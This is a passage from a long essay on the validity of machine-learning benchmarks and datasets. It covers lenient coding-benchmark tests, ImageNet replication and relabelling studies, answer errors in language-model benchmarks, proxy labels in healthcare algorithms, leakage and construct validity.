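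Yu and colleagues' results suggest that making the problems harder did not make the tests better. On a sample of 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, their stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. One issue required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied one.

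OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, but both benchmarks are still in use. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that companies kept reporting scores with footnotes about possible memorisation, and argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of its audits. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) adapted 700 problems from SWE-bench Pro for a new benchmark. They also found that new features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of its problems but only about 45% of what programmers asked for in longer sessions with a coding agent. The other requests included questions, planning and code review, which are harder to check with tests.

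Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's standards in the metric. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks in which a system earns partial credit against a list of criteria. Some criteria are compulsory because a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. For nearly half of the tasks, the builders also checked the grader on sample patches, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and attempts to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five of its attempts, so a metric that required a complete solution every time would give much lower scores for the same work.

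### Is a crude metric good enough if it correlates?

Careful judgement takes a lot of time and money, and it is not very consistent. The maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. A crude metric costs little to run and gives the same answer every time. It may do no harm as long as systems that score well on it also do well by the careful standard. Fixed metrics are also useful in research because they let many groups compare their results.

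METR says that benchmarks carry useful information and that people can use them to compare models. In Yu and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the order had not changed. A system that scores 40 points higher than another on the original tests is very probably better.

But a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how accurate the scores themselves are. If every system's score were 20 points too high, the rankings would be the same, but a company that expected a system to fix 80% of its issues would find that it fixed only 60%. The correlation is also less useful for comparing the best systems, which is what people most often want to do. The top five on the original leaderboard were within 2.4 points of each other, so even small errors in the metric could change their order.

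The correlation can also weaken once developers optimise for the metric. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which models wrote patches and then revised them using tests that another system generated. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden.

| Patches that passed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before | After | GPT-4o, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generated tests | 229 | 251 | 176 | 198 |
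| Both the generated and the hidden tests | 179 | 187 | 118 | 127 |

For each model, revision produced 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but only 8 or 9 more that also passed the hidden tests. Before revision, 78% of the Claude patches that passed the generated tests also passed the hidden ones, compared with 36% of the net gain of 22. Someone who expected the 78% rate to hold would have predicted about twice the improvement that occurred on the hidden tests. These results cover one revision method and two older models, and other methods or models may do better.

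## Experiments that compare a dataset with its description

Software benchmarks can misjudge a correct patch because of their tests. The inputs and reference answers in a dataset can also depart from the task description, whatever metric goes with them. Researchers have measured this in three ways:

- **Collecting again.** They follow the original procedure to gather new items and compare scores on the old and new sets. A difference shows that scores depend on something the written procedure left open.
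- **Labelling again.** They keep the items but ask for the answers in a more careful way. This shows how many stored answers are wrong, or are only one of several right ones.
- **Selecting by description.** They choose new items using only the written definitions, without looking at the items. A difference shows what the original selection added to the definitions.

Most of these experiments concern ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. The task is to say which of 1,000 classes a photograph shows. The builders took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and gives each group a short definition. They searched Flickr and other sites for each class, then showed the results to Mechanical Turk workers, who picked the images that contained the object. The 2012 version has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers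 normally test on the validation images because the labels of the official test set are secret.

ImageNet was once the main measure of progress in computer vision. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers reduced the error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. (Those figures allow a model five guesses per image. The accuracies below allow one.)

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

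Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took new Flickr images from about the same period and reused the original instructions. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for those too.

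They then built three test sets, each with ten images per class, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

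The matched set was meant to reproduce the original, whose images averaged 0.71. On this set, the best model of the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain such a drop, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. Another suspect was overfitting, because researchers had spent years tuning their models on the same 50,000 images. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the accuracies roughly followed a straight line:

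new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old images would score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to 11.1. The models' ranking also stayed almost the same, which matters for the case for benchmarks. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder because people had selected them slightly differently. They also noted that many ImageNet classes have no exact definition.

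Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. They compare it to matching a pile of rigged coins, which always land heads, with a pile of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time in future.

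With only about ten workers per image, selection frequencies also depended partly on chance. The original images had already been selected for quality, whereas the new candidates came straight from a search. A candidate with a measured frequency of 0.7 was therefore more likely than an original image with the same measurement to have a true frequency below 0.7. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, the share is 10/14, or 71%, with ten workers and 91% with 40.

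Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new, matched images 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

This is a strong reply to the claim that models fail on new images of the same kind, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the three new test sets. All three consist of Flickr photographs that people had checked against the class, yet average accuracy on them varies by about 14 points, depending on how many workers had to recognise the object for a photograph to be included. The class definitions don't specify how recognisable an object has to be.

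### New labels for the same images

Collecting a dataset again by the same procedure repeats any faults in that procedure, so it can't reveal them. One fault was that the instruction only asked workers whether an image contained one particular object. The task is to choose among 1,000 classes, and the workers didn't know what the others were. A worker asked about "passenger car" may well accept a picture of a school bus, unaware that "school bus" is also a class.

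Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested the effect on 10,000 validation images. They used models to suggest other labels and asked workers the original question about each one. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. When different workers had to choose between several labels at once, they chose far fewer labels. This suggests that the original question caused much of the confusion.

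More than a fifth of the images showed objects from two or more classes. In 650 of these 2,156 images, most workers thought that the label did not name the main object. A photograph labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may mostly show a military uniform, which is another class. Models still predicted the ImageNet label for such images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. They had apparently learned which objects ImageNet tends to name, a mapping that differs from naming the main object and that most people would not notice.

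Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. Six models proposed labels, and the team kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed label was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team discarded the other 3,163 because no label fitted. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

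For the earlier half of the models tested, each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 for the later half. So part of the later progress came from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labels. Recht and colleagues had found no such decline, perhaps because their new test set was made by the same procedure and had the same quirks. The two studies also tested different models.

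The "desktop computer" class shows how strong these habits can be. Most photographs in this class also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which all have their own classes. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. The computer may simply have been the most prominent object in many of the pictures, but prominence can't explain the results for pickelhaubes.

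### Classes that don't fit their definitions

Some labels are wrong because a whole class drifted away from its definition. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the WordNet definitions with the pictures:

- **Sunglass.** WordNet defines this as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. The pictures show sunglasses, which also have a class of their own.
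- **Canoe.** All the validation images show kayaks, although the training images include many real canoes. A model called OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to text, recognised 48% of these images under the name "canoe" and 100% under "kayak".
- **Black-footed ferret.** An expert found one black-footed ferret among the 50 validation images. Most of the others were domestic ferrets.

The definition of "sunglass" is clear, but the dataset's images don't match it. Other definitions overlap. WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as a grey or tawny cat "mottled with black", and a grey cat with black stripes arguably fits both. More than a quarter of ImageNet consists of wild animals, but its builders consulted no wildlife experts, according to *Bugs in the Data* (2022).

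The images in a class can also be correctly labeled but unrepresentative. Of the 50 validation images of planetariums, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. These 34 pass verification because their labels are correct.

Kisel and colleagues compared the results of several teams that had tried to correct the validation labels. They found that 57.2% of the images had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies agreed completely on only 33% of the validation set. Each team had interpreted the classes in its own way. Where the studies agreed, the original label was right for nearly 94% of the images.

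### The 2026 relabelling and current models

The newest attempt is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators studied the classes in related groups, revised the definitions where necessary and relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, counting the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one correct label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier studies.

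That last difference depends partly on the instruction. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. The annotators zoomed in and labelled things a few dozen pixels wide, such as a sock on a distant passer-by, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the instruction to objects that a viewer notices immediately. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. They had expected their earlier analysis of ImageNet's flaws to be enough to write reliable guidelines, but they had to keep revising the guidelines during the work.

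The new labels helped some models more than others. The table leaves out images that show no ImageNet class.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels (%) | Accuracy on new labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models that accept both text and images. SigLIP2-g matches images to text, and the last two are classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. Scores are higher on the new labels partly because a model can now match any of several labels. This applies to every model, but the two classifiers gained little, presumably because they had already learned which object the ImageNet label would name. SigLIP2-g overtook EfficientNetV2 on the new labels, so the ranking of these two models depends on which labels are used.

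On the 2,763 single-label images where the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46.1% and EVA-02 scored 35.6%, although EVA-02 usually scores higher. These images are hard for every model, but EVA-02 may also be repeating mistakes it learned from ImageNet.

Models can also help people correct their labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's label or added it to their own. In the rest, they left their own label unchanged, so the model could not have replaced them.

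Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set are mislabelled. When GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer for an image, that answer contradicted the stored label more often in the rebuilt set than in ImageNet. The estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets. If the rebuilt set is harder, the models may make more mistakes there, and the true number could be lower.

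### Checking the answers in language-model benchmarks

Similar audits of language-model benchmarks are common now. MMLU, a popular test from 2021, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors, and many of these had a wrong reference answer. Other questions left out information needed to answer them. The law questions, for example, assume US law without mentioning it, so an answer that is correct under Scots law could be marked wrong.

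Removing the faulty questions can change which model looks best. Among ten leading models, Llama 3.1 405B moved from eighth place in virology to joint first. The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 43 virology questions remained and the joint winners got about 40 right, compared with about 39 for the next group.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also has errors, at a rate of about 5% according to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. One problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". The team gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions explained more than half of the apparent failures.

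The rest were real mistakes. In one example, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the January 2025 models misidentified what "it" refers to. Researchers who blame all the remaining errors on bad labels would miss mistakes like this one.

Audits from 2026 suggest that the error rate depends on the kind of question. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports errors in 221 of 4,308 English questions, or 5.1%. In a set of reasoning problems, only one answer in 1,000 was wrong. In Web Questions, the error rate was 13.4%, mainly because questions allowed several answers or the right answer had changed, as with the world's tallest building.

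*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels in benchmarks to mechanical labelling rules, ambiguous questions and mistakes copied from older datasets. It also examines reward models, which score the answers of other models. One agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, which suggests that it may have been trained on the benchmark.

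Correcting the answers in a dataset doesn't always change how models rank. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answers to 612 medical questions, most of which the models under test had disagreed on or got wrong. When it objected to a published answer, a second reviewer had to defend that answer, and 125 objections survived. Without those questions, all twelve models scored two to three points higher, and their order stayed the same except that two tied models were now slightly apart. Doctors still need to review the objections, since the model that raised them may share the other models' mistakes.

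Many audits check only the questions that some model gets wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), which reports on an AI model for Arabic and audits the 15 benchmark sets it uses, notes that this misses faults in questions that every selected model answers "correctly". If the models and the answer key share an error, these audits don't check the question. Checking answers also verifies only the answer key, not whether the questions suit the task described. Even if MMLU's law questions all had the right answers under US law, they would still be a poor test of law in general.

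### Choosing photographs by their captions

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would look like if nobody had looked at the pictures while choosing them. They used LAION, a collection of 400 million images from the web with the text that accompanied them. An image could enter a class if its text met two conditions:

- The text contained one of the WordNet names for the class.
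- The text was similar enough in meaning to the name and definition, according to CLIP, a model that can compare texts and images.

The similarity check is necessary because a word can have several meanings. "Puma" is a WordNet name for the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to the sportswear brand. About 21 million images met the first condition. After the similarity check, Shirali and Hardt removed images that fitted several classes and images that showed the class name as text. The remaining 822,000 images, in 915 classes, form the dataset they call LAIONet.

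Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Weighting the classes by their frequency on the web lowered the scores by another 5 to 10 points. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the LAIONet images were significantly more varied than the ImageNet images, and the models did worst in the classes where this difference was largest. The LAIONet images don't seem to be harder in general, since CLIP's accuracy differed by only about two points between the datasets.

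The explanation concerns what the selection depends on. Let X be the image, T its text, and S = 1 mean that the image was selected. If selection depends only on the text, then

p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T)

If images are selected by caption alone, the fact that an image was selected gives no information about what it looks like beyond what its caption gives. A caption such as "our canoe" fits many different photographs, so selecting by caption leaves most of the variety in place. When people look at the images before choosing, they can favour some over others with the same caption, so selection can then give further information about an image's appearance.

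Suppose 100 photographs have captions that mention a canoe. In 60, the canoe is in full view on a lake, and in 40 it is half hidden or strapped to a car roof. Selecting by caption keeps all 100. If workers accept 90% of the clear views and 30% of the others, they keep 54 and 12, so clear views make up 82% of the class instead of 60%. The class has become narrower, even though its definition hasn't changed and every accepted picture shows a canoe.

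Shirali and Hardt tested this explanation in three further ways. They compared the test sets of Recht and colleagues and found that the images were more alike when more workers had to agree on them. They also looked at the original Flickr text for about a third of ImageNet's training images. Some of it fitted other classes better, so the text alone couldn't explain why those images were in their class. Finally, they searched LAION for images whose text resembled the ImageNet captions. In almost 70% of the classes, the images they found were more varied than ImageNet's.

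The drop could have other causes. LAION's images come from a wider range of websites than ImageNet's and are mostly newer. Nobody checked all of LAIONet by eye, so some captions may name things that aren't in the picture. CLIP's steady accuracy suggests there aren't many such errors, but CLIP also helped to choose the texts, which gives it an advantage. The comparison between the sets of Recht and colleagues is more convincing here because those images came from the same source and people had checked them.

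LAIONet's selection depended on the images as well as their text, because LAION's builders had already used CLIP to discard images that didn't match their text. This filter probably removed some of the stranger images, so a selection without it might differ from ImageNet even more.

### How much the definitions settled

ImageNet's class definitions were usually enough to decide whether a label was correct. About 88% of the original labels name something in the picture, according to the ReImageNet count. The definitions gave much less guidance on which label to choose when several were correct, and almost none on which photographs should represent a class.

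The choice of photographs affected scores more than labelling errors did. Correcting the labels raised accuracy by 0.05 to 6 points, depending on the model. Changing how many workers had to recognise an object for a photograph to be included moved average accuracy by about 14 points, even though Recht and colleagues had removed the wrongly labelled images they found in each set. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, but it suggests that checking every label in a dataset would not remove the larger effect of how the photographs were chosen.

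A better description could have prevented some of these problems by merging "sunglass" with "sunglasses", or by specifying objects in unusual positions as well as clear views. It would not have helped where the builders had a clear definition but collected something else, as they did with the lens that starts fires. Some gaps are also hard to foresee. Volkov and colleagues knew ImageNet's flaws well, but they discovered the tiny sock problem only after their annotators had started labelling.

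## Assumptions the dataset adds without saying so

Anyone who reads the label "canoe" and looks at a photograph of a kayak can see that something is wrong. Other differences between a description and a dataset remain even when every entry is accurate. They come from assumptions that the builders made when they decided what to record, and four of these are common:

- The recorded label is the quantity that the description names.
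- The input contains enough information to settle the output.
- Everything in the dataset will be known when the system is in use.
- A high score shows that the system has a certain ability.

(Builders may also assume that each input has one right answer, or that their photographs are a fair sample, as earlier sections described.)

These assumptions are easy to miss because nobody needs the task description once the dataset exists. A program computes accuracy by comparing a model's outputs with the stored labels, and it would give the same result if someone renamed a column of medical costs "medical need". The philosopher Eran Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this comparison with labels the "label-matching" conception of accuracy. Its main advantage is simplicity, since a person can count how often a skin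 cancer model matches the biopsy results without knowing any dermatology.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in place of the one the task description names. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender who wants to predict creditworthiness but instead predicts whether a borrower will miss a payment.

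Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because these programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its input was a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

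The team had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with their health. They measured health by the number of active chronic conditions and by readings such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. To explain the gap in cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the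 way doctors treat Black patients.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

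The team then trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
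| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A developer who looked only at overall performance might have thought the choice unimportant, because each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others.

Predicting costs is a reasonable task, and one aim of the programme was to reduce them. The mistake was to treat predicted costs as a prediction of need. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it leaves out illnesses that no doctor has recorded. If Black patients have more unrecorded illnesses, the true gap in health is wider than the study found. The hospital also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme, but its records did not measure benefit.

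The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at the same risk scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same patients, inputs and training process.

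### How a goal becomes a target variable

Developers often choose a proxy because the quantity they want isn't in any database. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants to hire good sales staff. The employer may be looking for personable people, but that quality is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easy to monitor, so the task becomes predicting each applicant's sales.

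Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team, following projects that included one on car loans. They found that people negotiated the definition of a problem as they worked, seldom with explicit ethical considerations in mind. The goal influenced the choice of data and methods, but the available data and methods also influenced the goal. A team may therefore come to define a good employee as one with high sales without ever deciding this in a meeting or writing it down.

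Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal a bad proxy if the test labels come from the same source. Passi and Barocas use the example of arrests as a proxy for crime. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same offences, the training and test labels both contain this distortion, and a model that reproduces it will score well. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect that costs were a bad proxy for health because they also had medical records, which gave them a separate measure of health.

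### Accurate records of the wrong outcome

A label can accurately record the right kind of quantity and still differ from what the description means. Tal's main example is from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Caruana trained a neural network on past patients' records, and it predicted deaths well, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

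The likely explanation, which doctors suggested, is that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Suppose that 20% of these patients would die under ordinary care but only 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. The records would then show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. A hospital that admitted patients by recorded risk would put the patients with asthma last, although their risk under ordinary care is twice as high.

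The dataset correctly recorded which patients died under the care they actually received, but the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. Developers can replace a cost label with an illness label because cost and illness are different kinds of quantity. Here both quantities are deaths from pneumonia, and no better label exists because nobody can observe who would have died under equal care. Developers have to estimate that from the records, using assumptions about how treatment affects patients. An experiment would give better evidence, but it would mean withholding special treatment from asthmatic patients.

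Actual deaths are the right target for some purposes, such as forecasting how many of a hospital's pneumonia patients will die next winter under its usual care. "Predict the risk of death" could describe this task or one that assumes different care, so the description has to specify the care.

Tal recommends a practice from metrology, the science of measurement. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Metrologists therefore estimate how far the conditions in each atomic clock differ from this ideal, and include the uncertainty when they state the clock's accuracy. Developers of medical models could do the same for the difference between recorded and intended outcomes. Their estimates would be much rougher, because physicists understand how magnetic fields affect caesium far better than anyone understands how a hospital's practices affect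 its death rate.

### When the input doesn't contain the answer

In 2020 the organisers of GermEval, a series of competitions in German language processing, asked teams to build systems that would reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades. The only input was short answers written by the students. Paullada and colleagues point out that this set-up implies that a few short texts contain enough information to predict an IQ score, and that an IQ score is a valid and relevant thing to measure about a person.

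Suppose that many students give the same short answer, and that 60% of them have above-average scores. Whatever a system predicts for that answer, it can be right at most 60% of the time. In general, the highest accuracy that any system can reach on an input x is

max p(y | x)

which is the probability of the most likely label y for that input. More training data or a larger model can't raise this limit. Only a more informative input can.

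A competition hides the limit because it produces a winner even if the inputs don't contain the answer. A system's predictions might have a correlation of 0.3 with the students' real scores. In a large dataset, this would be far better than chance, but the predictions would account for only 9% of the variation in scores (0.3 squared). The result would show that the texts contain some information related to IQ, but not enough to rank individual students reliably.

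A dataset's inputs may also contain the wrong kind of information about the label. In several studies, researchers have trained models to predict people's sexuality from photographs of their faces. Paullada and colleagues cite an audit of one such model by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who found that it had learned to spot stereotypical choices in grooming and self-expression. These choices are far from universal and easy to change, so the model's accuracy doesn't support the idea that sexuality is visible in the face itself. One could test for this error by photographing the same people with different hair, make-up and glasses, and checking whether the predictions change.

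Asking whether a person could do the task from the same input is a useful first check, but it can be too strict, because the input may contain information that people can't detect. In 2018, researchers at Google found that a model could usually predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. When a model succeeds at a task that people can't do, developers should find out what information it is using before they claim that it has learned the task in the description.

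### Information that arrives too late

A row in a dataset often combines facts recorded at different times. A hospital record may contain a patient's symptoms on arrival, the drugs doctors prescribed two days later and the final diagnosis. If the task is to predict the final diagnosis when the patient arrives, the prescriptions are not yet available. Training a model on them causes *leakage*, which means that the training data contain information about the answer that the model won't have in use.

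A 2018 study used health records to predict which patients would develop high blood pressure within a year. In 2021, Filho and colleagues pointed out that the model's inputs included drugs for high blood pressure. Someone taking these drugs has probably been diagnosed already, although some of the drugs also treat other conditions. The model would be most useful for undiagnosed people, who would not normally be taking the drugs.

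A held-out test does not detect this, because the test patients' records list the drugs too. The error appears when doctors use the model on patients who have not started treatment, or when researchers remove the suspect inputs and the score falls. (The pneumonia models did not have this problem with asthma, since a doctor can know about a patient's asthma on arrival.)

Poor results in use can have causes other than leakage. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Leakage could produce this result, but so could a difference between the patients in the evaluation and those whose records the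 developers used. Telling the two apart requires knowing when each input was recorded.

### From a task to an ability

Some tasks, such as translation, are useful in themselves. Others are useful mainly as tests. Hardly anyone needs a machine to decide whether one caption entails another, but researchers hope that success will show something about language understanding. Schlangen sets out the reasoning, which most papers leave implicit. It has three premises and a conclusion:

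1. To be good at a task T, a system must have a set of abilities, C_T.
2. These are among the abilities, C_L, that competent language users have and use, so C_T ⊆ C_L.
3. By modelling T, researchers model the abilities in C_T.
4. Modelling T is therefore progress towards modelling language competence.

The first premise can be tested only if it names specific abilities. The claim that a task requires working out the grammatical structure of a sentence could be false, so it is worth testing, whereas "Task T requires the ability to do task T" is always true. The original paper on visual question answering claimed that the task needs object detection and commonsense reasoning, among other things. Yet models answered many of the questions in its dataset correctly without being given the images, and so without any object detection.

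That result is evidence against the dataset, but not necessarily against the task, which might require the abilities if the data were better. Schlangen adds that people may need an ability for a task that a machine can do without it, because people can't pick up the statistical patterns the machine uses. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because the first premise seems plausible on the grounds that people would need the abilities, but the conclusion is about machines.

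The second premise depends on how people do the task, which dataset builders rarely investigate. Annotators may rely on abilities that have little to do with language. For instance, someone who knows that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a Nirvana song may judge an entailment item differently from someone who doesn't, even if both speak English equally well.

The third premise can fail if the task needs only a small part of an ability. A model trained on photographs that never show more than five objects might learn to count those objects but fail to count a flock of sheep. In an earlier paper, Schlangen calls the strongest form of the premise *exhaustivity*, meaning that the task requires every part of the ability, so a model built for it could handle any other task that needs the same ability. One can check this by testing the model on a second dataset that represents the same task differently,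 and then on a different task that should need the same ability.

When Schlangen wrote this, researchers usually trained a separate model on each benchmark, so a score measured how well a learning method could pick up an ability from that dataset. Today's language models are more like people taking an intelligence test, who learned elsewhere, because developers often give the models a benchmark's questions without first training them on its examples. This makes the third premise more plausible, as long as the questions were not in the training data anyway. It adds little support for the first, since frontier models can still answer many questions about a video without being shown it.

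Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that researchers can study abilities separately and combine them later. Schlangen notes that there is no theory of whether or how language competence divides into such abilities.

### Benchmarks of general ability

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and must infer them from tests. Broader claims are harder to support. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can support claims about "general" vision or language understanding.

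Raji and colleagues give the example of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English language tasks. Its builders collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of their colleagues, rather than working systematically from a theory of the skills involved in language understanding. They filtered the proposals largely by practical criteria such as licences, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues count eight tasks in the final set, half of which are forms of inference. They find little in GLUE on how context affects meaning or on the proper handling of negation. GLUE also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a low score does not show which of them a model lacks.

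Their other example is ImageNet, which one of its creators later called an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". In an analysis of the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

Companies may extend the claims further. In 2021, a Microsoft model scored higher than people on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, which had eight tasks, all in English. Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

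Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model generalises across the tasks it includes. Scores on an arbitrary collection of tasks might also predict how useful a model will be elsewhere. BERT, a language model from 2018, first showed its strength on GLUE and later proved useful for many other purposes. Researchers can check how well GLUE scores predict results on other tasks without assuming that GLUE measures language understanding in general.

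### How often builders define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined the ability or other phenomenon that the benchmark was supposed to measure. But 47.8% of these definitions were contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. By these figures, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

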